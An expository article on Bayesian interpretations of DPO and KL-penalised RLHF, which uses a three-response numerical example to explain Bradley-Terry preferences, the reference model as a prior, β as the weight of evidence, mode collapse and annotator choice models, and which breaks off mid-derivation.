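# Bayesian interpretations of preference-based fine-tuning objectives

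## Preference data, the DPO loss and three uses of Bayes' rule

Preference-based fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on large amounts of text and adjusts it using records of which of two responses to a prompt someone preferred. These judgements are often easier to collect than well-written example answers. The simplest widely used method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on models with up to six billion parameters, on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

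Researchers have interpreted DPO and related methods as Bayesian updating, the revision of prior probabilities in light of evidence. The initial model, which already favours some responses over others, resembles a prior, and the data that shift it resemble evidence. Applying Bayes' rule also requires specifying an unknown quantity, and researchers have chosen different ones. The unknown may be the response to produce, a distribution over responses that the annotator consults, or the policy itself.

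### Pairs, policies and a running example

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in y. Researchers call this distribution over complete responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

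A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. In the standard procedure, developers fine-tune a model on good demonstrations, then draw two responses to each prompt from it and ask an annotator to pick one. A frozen copy of this fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, written π_ref. Preference fine-tuning starts from the reference model, and the training objective compares the policy with it throughout. Developers who reuse someone else's preference data may not have the model that generated the responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend instead using a model trained to imitate the chosen responses, so the reference model may already contain information from the preference data.

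Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score, or reward. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average reward while penalising departures from the reference model. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two, the policy and the reference model.

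A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so the example below uses invented numbers for a prompt with only three.

| Response | Reference probability | Annotator strength | Policy partway through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The reference model mostly produces A, and the annotator likes C best. KL divergence measures how far a policy has departed from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. All logarithms here and below are natural. The KL divergence is 0.047 for the partly trained policy, and would be 0.585 for a policy that had moved all the way to probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for A, B and C.

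### The Bradley-Terry model

Learning from choices requires an assumption about how preferences produce them. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, also called the Luce choice rule. Each response has a positive strength, and the probability that one response beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of both. If A, B and C have strengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, C beats A with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. C beats B with probability 0.625, and B beats A with probability 0.6. Under this model, the annotator is noisy and picks A over C in about 29% of comparisons.

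Papers on fine-tuning usually write the model in logistic form. If each strength is exp(r), where r is the reward of the response, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For C and A the difference in rewards is log 0.5 − log 0.2, or 0.92, and σ(0.92) is again 0.71.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so multiplying every strength by ten, or adding the same constant to every reward, changes no choice probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. This is convenient for DPO, but it makes it hard to tell whether a response is any good. All three responses in the example might be poor. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues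 that scores from Bradley-Terry reward models rank responses but provide no trustworthy threshold for accepting one.

The model also requires the odds of C over A (5 to 2) to equal the odds of C over B (5 to 3) times the odds of B over A (3 to 2). This rules out cycles, and critics doubt that groups of annotators choose so consistently. One can also derive the formula by treating each response's perceived quality as a random draw rather than a fixed number, with the annotator preferring the response whose draw is higher. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a proof that Bradley-Terry follows when the draws come from Gumbel distributions (a skewed, single-peaked family) of fixed shape.

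### Reading the DPO loss

For one preference pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The ratio π/π_ref measures how far a response has risen or fallen since the start of fine-tuning. In the partly trained policy C has doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, so its log-ratio is 0.69. A has slipped from 0.6 to 0.5, for a log-ratio of −0.18. The loss takes the difference, 0.88, and multiplies it by β, a positive coefficient that sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy. The function σ then turns the result into a Bradley-Terry probability, with β log(π/π_ref) in the place of the reward. With β = 1 that probability is 0.71, and the loss on a pair in which C beat A is 0.35. At the start of training, when policy and reference model coincide,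 every log-ratio is zero and every pair costs 0.69, whatever the reference probabilities are.

The partly trained policy still produces A two and a half times as often as C. The loss nevertheless counts the pair as correctly ordered, because it compares how far each response's probability has moved, not which response is now more probable. The chosen response doesn't have to become more probable either. A policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.72 and 0.08 has exactly the same loss on this pair, although C has fallen below its starting probability. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert warns of this risk and describes a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter model in which the margin between chosen and rejected responses widened while the probability of the chosen ones gradually fell.

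Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite preference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. For the partly trained policy at β = 1, the weight is 0.29 when C beat A and 0.71 when A beat C, so each of the annotator's rarer choices has a larger effect than each common one. The effects cancel on average, and training settles, when the implied probability equals the true frequency of 0.714. This requires C's ratio to be 2.5 times A's, compared with 2.4 times in the partly trained policy.

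With a smaller β of 0.1, the model matches the same choices only when C's ratio is 2.5^10, or about 9,500, times A's. In this sense, a small β lets the preferences count for more. Values of β from different training recipes are not directly comparable. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, set β to 5 for a small mathematical model, but they average the log-ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it as the original loss does, so that length alone does not strengthen the signal.

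Developers of open models now use DPO as one stage among several. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, place it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes DPO after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online variant in which the developers sample both responses from the current policy and rank them with a reward model. People may have no part in the choices. For the reasoning models in the Olmo 3 family, every chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion. The label records which model wrote the text, so it is hard to say whose strengths a Bradley-Terry fit to such pairs would estimate.

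### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule turns a prior, the probabilities of some hypotheses before seeing the evidence, into a posterior, their probabilities after seeing it. Each hypothesis has a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The posterior probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

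An analyst considers two hypotheses about the annotator, each with a prior of 0.5. Under the first, the annotator has the strengths in the table and picks C over A with probability 0.71. Under the second, the annotator is indifferent and picks C half the time. When the annotator picks C, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.357 and 0.25, which rescale to posteriors of 0.59 for the first hypothesis and 0.41 for the second. Three such choices in a row would raise the first hypothesis to 0.74.

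Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and adopts whichever hypothesis makes the evidence most probable. It would therefore settle on the table after a single choice, without recording how weak the evidence was. DPO training is maximum likelihood in this sense, because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded choices. Minimising that loss yields a single policy.

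### Three things that may be unknown

The best-known Bayesian reading of DPO applies Bayes' rule to the response instead of the annotator. The reference model is the prior, with 0.6 on A, and the factor exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1, is the posterior over responses. Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on this formula, which they derive as the policy that best balances reward against KL divergence from the reference model. With β = 1 and the logarithms of the annotator's strengths as rewards, the products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, and the posterior is 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. At these probabilities, the opposing gradient terms also cancel for all three pairs.

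Alternatively, the unknown is the annotator's implicit preference distribution, p*. Suppose that the strengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are the probabilities that p* assigns to A, B and C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives an ordinary conditional probability. If a draw from p* is either A or C, it is C with probability 0.71. The annotator's choices are evidence about p*, and a policy that reproduced p* would answer with C half the time.

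In the remaining reading, the unknown is the policy or the reward function. The two are linked in DPO because, once the reference model and β are fixed, any policy π defines a reward β log(π/π_ref). A posterior over policies weights candidate policies by how well each accounts for a finite set of preference pairs. The analyst's two hypotheses are a simple case of this, with two candidate reward functions. Ordinary DPO does not compute such a posterior.

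All three readings involve a probability distribution called a posterior, so they are easy to confuse. For example, someone who mistook the DPO policy for the annotator's distribution would see 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19 and conclude that the annotator favours A. But A loses to each of the others more often than it wins, and its lead in the policy comes entirely from the reference model.

A second mistake is to read the spread of the policy as doubt about the annotator. The 0.19 on C is the rate at which the policy produces C, not a 19 per cent credence that C is the best response. A million comparisons would determine the annotator's strengths almost exactly but leave the posterior over responses at 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19, whereas a posterior over policies would concentrate around a single candidate. If an engineer accidentally duplicated every pair in the dataset, the minimum of the DPO loss would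 stay where it was. The analyst, who had reached 0.74 after three choices, would count six and wrongly move to 0.89, because the copies add no new evidence.

For the same reason, β is a poor measure of the strength of a prior over policies. Such a prior ordinarily has less influence as comparisons accumulate, but β still affects the result with unlimited data. As the annotator makes more choices, C's ratio converges to 2.5 times A's when β = 1 and to about 9,500 times A's when β = 0.1.

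Probabilistic reward models add another distribution that is easy to misread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a network to output a distribution over the quality of a single response, and treats a wide distribution as a sign of low confidence. This may well be useful where annotators disagree. But training still selects one setting of the parameters by minimising a negative log-likelihood, so the width measures variation in quality scores under one fitted model and does not include uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

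## The reference model as a prior over responses

The posterior over responses is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. We can derive it in a few lines of algebra from the penalised reward of RLHF, even though that objective contains no explicit prior or evidence term. DPO follows from the posterior with a little more algebra.

### From penalised reward to posterior

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation, and suppose that every response y has a known reward r(y). The objective is

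J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all responses. The sum on the left is the average reward, and the sum on the right is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

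The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Writing the denominator as Z π*(y) and moving the constant out of the sum gives

J(π) = −β KL(π, π*) + β log Z.

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, reaching zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the highest achievable value is β log Z.

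In the running example, with β = 1 and the logarithms of the annotator's strengths as rewards, Z is 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.26, and the highest possible value of the objective is log 0.26, or −1.347. The reference model scores −1.396 and the partly trained policy −1.352. A policy that always answered C would have the best average reward, −0.693, but its KL divergence of 2.303 would lower its total to −2.996.

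The algebra assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. A network that cannot represent π* can at best minimize KL(π, π*) over the distributions it can represent. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

### Optimality as evidence

The factor exp(r/β) in π* takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian interpretation requires an event that has this likelihood. Levine (2018) supplies one in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on control as inference. Levine adds a binary variable to each step of a decision problem to indicate whether the step is optimal, and sets the probability that it is optimal to exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. If the environment is deterministic, conditioning on every step being optimal gives each feasible sequence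 of actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Levine grants that the definition can look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by the posterior it produces.

Writing text is deterministic, because choosing a token appends it to the existing text. In environments with chance events, the same calculation favours actions with a small probability of a very high reward, even when their likely outcomes are terrible. Levine uses an approximate method for those environments.

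Levine also assumes a uniform prior over actions and points out that this loses no generality, since the reward can absorb any other prior. For a language model, a uniform prior with reward r + β log π_ref yields the same posterior as the prior π_ref with reward r. The reference model is therefore not the only mathematically valid choice of prior. Calling it the prior makes sense because it exists before preference training and already assigns a probability to every response.

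Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this framework to fine-tuning. They derive the case β = 1 and require rewards of zero or less, so that exp(r) can be a probability. Let O be the event that a response is optimal. In the running example its probability is 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, and a response drawn from the reference model is optimal with probability 0.26, which is Z again. For any policy π,

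log P(O) = log Σ π(y) · [π_ref(y) exp(r(y))/π(y)] ≥ Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y))/π(y)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side, the average reward minus the KL divergence from the reference model, is J(π) at β = 1. Raising J therefore raises a lower bound on log P(O). The gap between the two is KL(π, π*), which is 0.005 for the partly trained policy. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior that is hard to compute by adjusting a more convenient distribution until it is as close as possible.

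Sometimes the event is literal. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the original model conditioned on inoffensiveness. One could sample from the posterior without training, by drawing responses from the original model and keeping each with probability exp(r). Out of 100 draws in the running example, this would keep on average 12 As, 9 Bs and 5 Cs, in the posterior proportions.

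The choice of a target distribution is thus separate from the choice of a method for reaching it, which Korbak and colleagues consider the main advantage of the Bayesian view. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply this separation to proprietary models whose parameters outsiders can't change. They study agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for instance in a simulated online shop. Their method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, estimates each copy's future reward with a separately trained network, and periodically drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones. With accurate estimates and enough copies, the surviving runs approximate a draw from the posterior. The method beat prompting baselines in three environments and, given enough computation, also beat models that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. However,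 the researchers usually want the single best run from the final sample, so the results support the method as a search procedure more than they support the posterior as a description of good behaviour.

### From the posterior to DPO

RLHF uses the formula for π* to go from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

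For C at β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.192/0.1) = 0.654 and log Z is −1.347. They sum to −0.693, the logarithm of C's strength. With a real prompt nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z. Substituting the formula for r into P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) gives

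P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) + β log Z − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) − β log Z ),

and the two terms in Z cancel. For C and A, the remaining log-ratios are 0.654 and −0.262, which differ by 0.916, and σ(0.916) is 0.71, the rate at which the annotator picks C. Replacing the unknown π* with a trainable policy π and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice produces the DPO loss.

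The formula for π*, its inversion and the cancellation require no preference data, because they are identities that hold wherever the reference model assigns positive probability. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of Bradley-Terry preferences has a matching reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), so the substitution excludes none of them. Conversely, any policy is the exact posterior for its own implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), so calling a DPO model a posterior is informative only with the added claim that this reward agrees with the annotator's.

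Training replaces π* with the policy that best fits the recorded choices. That policy equals π* only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the comparisons are unlimited. Suppose an annotator compares A with C three times and happens to pick C every time. For every β, the loss then keeps falling however large C's ratio grows relative to A's. With unlimited comparisons, A would sometimes win, which would stop this growth.

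The comparisons must also connect all the responses. If annotators only compare A with B, the loss at β = 1 reaches its minimum whenever A is four-thirds as probable as B. The policies (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.04, 0.03, 0.93) both satisfy this, but the second answers C almost every time although nobody has judged C. The KL-penalised objective avoids this ambiguity because its penalty covers every response, not just the compared ones. Adding comparisons of B with C would also remove the ambiguity, since the Bradley-Terry model would then determine the preference between A and C.

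When both responses come from the reference model, as in the standard procedure, any response with positive probability will eventually appear. In the example, 18% of pairs would contain C and a different response. But a real model can produce so many responses that almost none of them will ever appear in a dataset.

### β as the weight of evidence

The factor exp(r/β) is the likelihood exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so multiplying the prior by it counts the same evidence 1/β times. Lowering β increases this number.

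| β | Times the evidence counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | ½ | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the value of β at which two responses become equally probable. It is the first response's reward minus the second's, divided by the second's reference log-probability minus the first's. For C and A this is 0.916/1.792, or about 0.51. The same calculation for the other pairs shows that B is the most probable response when β is between about 0.46 and 0.58, although neither the reference model nor the annotator ranks it first.

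"Once" has meaning only relative to a reward scale, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the posterior unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model provides a scale by making the difference between two rewards the log-odds of a single comparison. At β = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the reference odds of C against A (1 to 6) by the odds that C wins one comparison (5 to 2), giving 5 to 12. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference odds by the tenth power of 5/2.

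In statistics, counting one observation ten times is a mistake. In fine-tuning, a developer may have good reason to make the responses annotators like far more frequent than a single application of Bayes' rule would. But choosing β is then a decision about how the model should behave, and the resulting posterior does not summarize what the evidence supports.

Developers can reach the same place in stages. Suppose they train a policy to its optimum, adopt it as the new reference model, and train again with the same reward and the same β. After one round the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The next round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, giving π_ref exp(2r/β), and after k rounds

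π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β).

Two rounds at β = 1 produce (0.32, 0.36, 0.33), the same as one round at β = 0.5, and ten rounds match the bottom row of the table. A modest β in each round therefore doesn't keep the final policy near the original model. Collecting new comparisons from the same annotator for each round doesn't help either. The new comparisons may improve the estimate of the annotator's preference strengths, but each round applies those strengths again. Actual pipelines also change the compared responses from round to round, and the effects of this have to be measured experimentally.

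If the rounds use different rewards, say one for helpfulness and one for safety, the exponents add in the same way, and the order of the rounds does not affect the final optimum, just as the order of two pieces of evidence does not affect a Bayesian posterior. This holds only if each round reaches its optimum and the later reward does not depend on the earlier policy.

### Collapse and the KL term

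Korbak and colleagues use the posterior to explain why fine-tuning needs the KL term. Without that term, the objective is average reward alone, and the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which is C in the running example. They cite reports of repetitive or less fluent output after reward maximisation in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

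They attribute the loss of other responses to the objective itself, and treat bad rewards and poor exploration as separate problems. Even if C were the best response, optimising the objective perfectly would eliminate A and B, and they argue that a language model should preserve a range of outputs. They think this applies even to translation and summarisation, where one might want only the best output, because a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty and the single most probable output is often poor.

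They also note that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning, performs about as well as RLHF's KL-penalised objective. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, generalises the point by treating RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

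Rafailov and colleagues likewise credit the KL term with preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action positive probability, so does the optimal policy, which therefore cannot become deterministic. The proof is correct but guarantees very little. At β = 0.1, the policy in the example still produces A about six times in 10,000 responses, but it answers C 98% of the time, and few users would notice the difference between this and complete collapse.

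GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses with equal reference probability whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the optimal policy makes the better response more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. They also examine equal rewards, which are standard in mathematical training, where every correct answer earns 1. The posterior then keeps the reference model's ratio between correct answers at every β, so a correct but unusual solution remains just as rare relative to the common one. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, since a β of 0.001 counts the reward evidence a thousand times, which overwhelms the prior, while equal rewards provide no evidence for one correct answer over another.

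*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* tests whether real training behaves this way by rewarding a three-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually "1", which the original model already favoured. The theory explains only part of this. Equal rewards preserve the odds between the two answers, so a run that settles on "2" has moved away from the optimum, and chance in sampling or optimisation must have caused that. The paper's conference abstract attributes the collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", but in this experiment the algorithm evidently contributed too.

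GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method sets a threshold for good responses, picks the good response with the highest reference probability as an anchor, and adjusts the rewards of the other good responses until all of them are equally probable in the target. If B and C count as good in the running example and β = 1, the method raises C's reward from −0.69 to −0.11, and the target becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The adjusted reward depends on the reference model, so the "likelihood" now cancels part of the prior. This may be sensible engineering, but it means the reward is no longer evidence independent of the prior.

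In the two-answer task, the method preserved both answers in many runs. On open-ended chat prompts, the gains were smaller and the original problem was less severe. The starting model produced 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.88 to 3.96 after standard training, a drop well within the measurement error. The adjusted rewards raised the number to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty.

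*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the direction of the divergence. KL(π, π*) averages over the policy's responses, so a policy can ignore part of the target with little penalty, whereas KL(π*, π) heavily penalises missing any response that the target makes probable. GX-Chen and colleagues had already disputed the general claim that minimising the first divergence concentrates the policy on one peak of the target while minimising the second makes it cover them all. They argue that the direction matters in this way only when the policy can't match the target. A sufficiently flexible policy reaches π* under either divergence, so if π* gives C a probability of 98%, the policy will too. Reversing the KL penalty against the reference model does change the target, but not necessarily by much. In the running example, the reversed penalty gives roughly (0.06, 0.06, 0.88)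 at β = 0.1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to the average-reward term and describes the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which pushes the policy towards producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The paper's account is compatible with what Korbak and colleagues prove about the optimum, but it conflicts with the impression their argument can give that adding a KL term of any size prevents collapse.

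### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Nobody observes the event "this response is optimal", and its probability is arbitrary when rewards are learned from preferences. Doubling all three strengths to 0.4, 0.6 and 1 would leave every choice probability unchanged but raise P(O) from 0.26 to 0.52. The posterior would also stay the same, because it depends only on ratios of likelihoods.

One can also give the numbers a meaning by constructing an event. Suppose the annotator picks one of the three responses, with probabilities equal to the strengths, and the reference model independently draws a response. The two responses match with probability 0.26, and given a match, the response is A, B or C with probabilities 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. At β = 0.5, the model's response would have to match two independent picks. This construction makes the posterior easier to interpret, but the picks are hypothetical,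 and no annotator could choose from all the responses a real model might give.

The derivation from the optimality event also takes the reward as given, although a statistician would normally want to infer it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes reinforcement learning as control of an unknown system, and presents K-learning, a modification of Levine's framework, as a principled way to handle the statistical part of the problem. Uncertainty about the reward requires a second distribution, over rewards or policies.

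Korbak and colleagues themselves raise an empirical difficulty. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and the Bayesian account, as they presented it, does not explain why. The posterior formula does predict such a curve near the reference model. Let V be the variance of the reward over responses from the reference model. For large β, the gain in average reward is about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²), so

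gain ≈ √(2V · KL).

In the running example, V is 0.088. At β = 1, the approximation predicts a gain of 0.098, and the true gain is 0.103. Even at β = 0.1, far outside the range where the expansion should work, it predicts 0.62 against a true value of 0.69. However, the approximation describes optimal policies for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured policies during training. It resolves the difficulty only if training passes close to those optima, and the Bayesian account gives no reason to expect that. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

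Stopping training early may have the same effect as the KL penalty. A training procedure without any KL term could multiply each response's probability by exp(ηr) at every step, for some small step size η, and then rescale. After n steps from the reference model, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(nηr), which is exactly the posterior with β = 1/(nη). With η = 0.01, stopping after 100 steps gives (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), and continuing to 1,000 gives the policy that almost always answers C. So the Bayesian formula can describe a policy trained without a KL penalty, in which case the number of steps sets the weight of the evidence. This weakens the claim that the KL term is what turns reinforcement learning into inference.

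Gradient training of a network does not follow this multiplicative rule, so how closely the two match has to be tested. The closest evidence is in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's outputs. In its basic form, this bonus amounts to a uniform prior over responses. Çağatan and Akgün trained summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and looked for over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while an independent judge finds that the summaries stop improving or get worse.

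For the smallest model, a low learning rate produced stable training and better summaries, and the results were similar with the entropy bonus set to zero. Slow training was evidently enough for that model without an explicit penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a learning rate of 5 × 10^(−8), although training with a KL penalty remained stable at a rate twenty times higher. The KL penalty seems to have contributed something that slow training did not. But each setting had only one run, and a low learning rate is not the same as an early stop, so the experiments don't show how much of the prior's influence comes from the penalty and how much from the starting point.

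### Fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, build a safety proposal on this reading. They suggest treating a pre-trained language model as a predictor of text that the world might produce, and getting useful work from it by having it predict, for example, the results of a human researcher's long project. Prompting conditions the prediction on certain words having appeared. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to extract a conditional distribution from the pre-trained model, and cite the Bayesian interpretation in support.

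The match is closest when the reward only rules out some texts. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Ruling out A in the running example would give B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which is ordinary conditioning on "not A". A preference reward reweights every response by degrees, so one has to invent an event to condition on, such as agreement with an annotator, to treat the result as a conditional distribution. The reference model in RLHF is also usually a fine-tuned model, not the pre-trained predictor that Hubinger and colleagues have in mind.

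Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition a predictor only on what its data could record. For example, one can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond really being there. Rewards have the same limitation, because a reward learned from annotators' judgements conditions at best on approval, and an answer can win approval without being true. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure that the predictive picture is the best description of models trained with RLHF. A small β gives further cause for doubt. At β = 0.1, the response that the reference model produced one time in ten makes up 98% of the output, so the prior's predictions have little influence on what the model writes.

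## What an annotator's choices are assumed to reveal

The posterior over responses is defined for a given reward, but developers have to estimate rewards from annotators' choices, and what the estimates mean depends on how annotators choose. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and uses it to compare pairs of them. Training a reward model is then density estimation, the statistical problem of recovering a distribution from data that depend on it.

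If this is right, p* is an obvious target for a preference-trained policy. Whether DPO reaches it depends on the preference process, the rule that turns p* into choices. Different processes can produce the same choices from different distributions, so preference data alone can't determine what the trained policy represents.

### Sampling from people

The simplest process is the Luce choice rule,

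P(y₁ beats y₂) = p*(y₁) / (p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with probabilities as the strengths. Dumoulin and colleagues take it from cognitive psychology, where researchers use it to draw samples from the categories in people's heads. Sanborn and Griffiths introduced that method in 2007 in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*.

They begin with a question that has a right answer. A person sees two objects, learns that one of them comes from a category such as "giraffe", and has to say which. Let p be the distribution of objects in the category and g the distribution that the other object comes from. If neither object is favoured in advance, Bayes' rule gives

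P(y₁ is the giraffe) = p(y₁)g(y₂) / (p(y₁)g(y₂) + p(y₂)g(y₁)).

When g is about the same for both objects, it cancels, leaving p(y₁)/(p(y₁) + p(y₂)). The Luce rule follows if people also pick each object with a frequency equal to this probability, which psychologists call probability matching.

To draw samples, the experimenter shows a person the current object beside a proposed replacement, keeps whichever the person picks, and repeats. If the category distribution is given by the strengths in the running example and all replacements are equally likely to be proposed, the process settles at shares of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. At those shares, moves from A to C happen in proportion to 0.2 × 0.714, and moves from C to A in proportion to 0.5 × 0.286. Both products are 0.143, so the shares stop changing.

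Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories they had taught. People learned to tell farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly, and then chose repeatedly which of two fish came from the farm. For the 40 people in the analysis, the recovered average heights matched the taught ones well, but the recovered spreads tended to be too wide. Perceptual noise or choices less consistent than the Luce rule implies could explain this. The analysis left out eight people whose sequences of choices had not converged, so it may overstate the agreement.

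Sanborn and Griffiths raise each probability in the rule to a power γ to allow for differences in how consistently people choose. The procedure then draws samples from a distribution proportional to p^γ, so the experimenter learns p only up to an unknown exponent.

Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, argue that someone trying to be right as often as possible would always pick the more probable object, so probability matching needs an explanation. The derivation also makes no sense for a quality like pleasantness, since a pleasant chord isn't drawn from a category the way a giraffe is. They instead assume that each object's utility has random error, which gives the same formula, as in the Gumbel derivation of Bradley-Terry. This assumption works for any quality, but the utility no longer has to be the logarithm of a probability.

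In their own test, people chose which of two colours better matched a word such as "lavender". Many of the colours the pairwise method produced fitted the word poorly, and rewording the question did not fix this. The sequences ran for only 30 steps, so the cause may be slow convergence rather than the Luce rule. For language models, the conceptual objection matters more, because an annotator choosing the better of two answers is doing something closer to judging chords than to identifying giraffes.

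### Recovering p* from pairs

If annotators do follow the Luce rule, an ordinary reward model recovers p*. For each pair, the training loss equals the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the model's, plus a term that does not depend on the reward. The divergence is never negative, and the reward log p* makes it zero for every pair at once. Any other reward that reaches the minimum must therefore also match the annotator on every pair that can occur, which requires

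r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log p*(y₁) − log p*(y₂).

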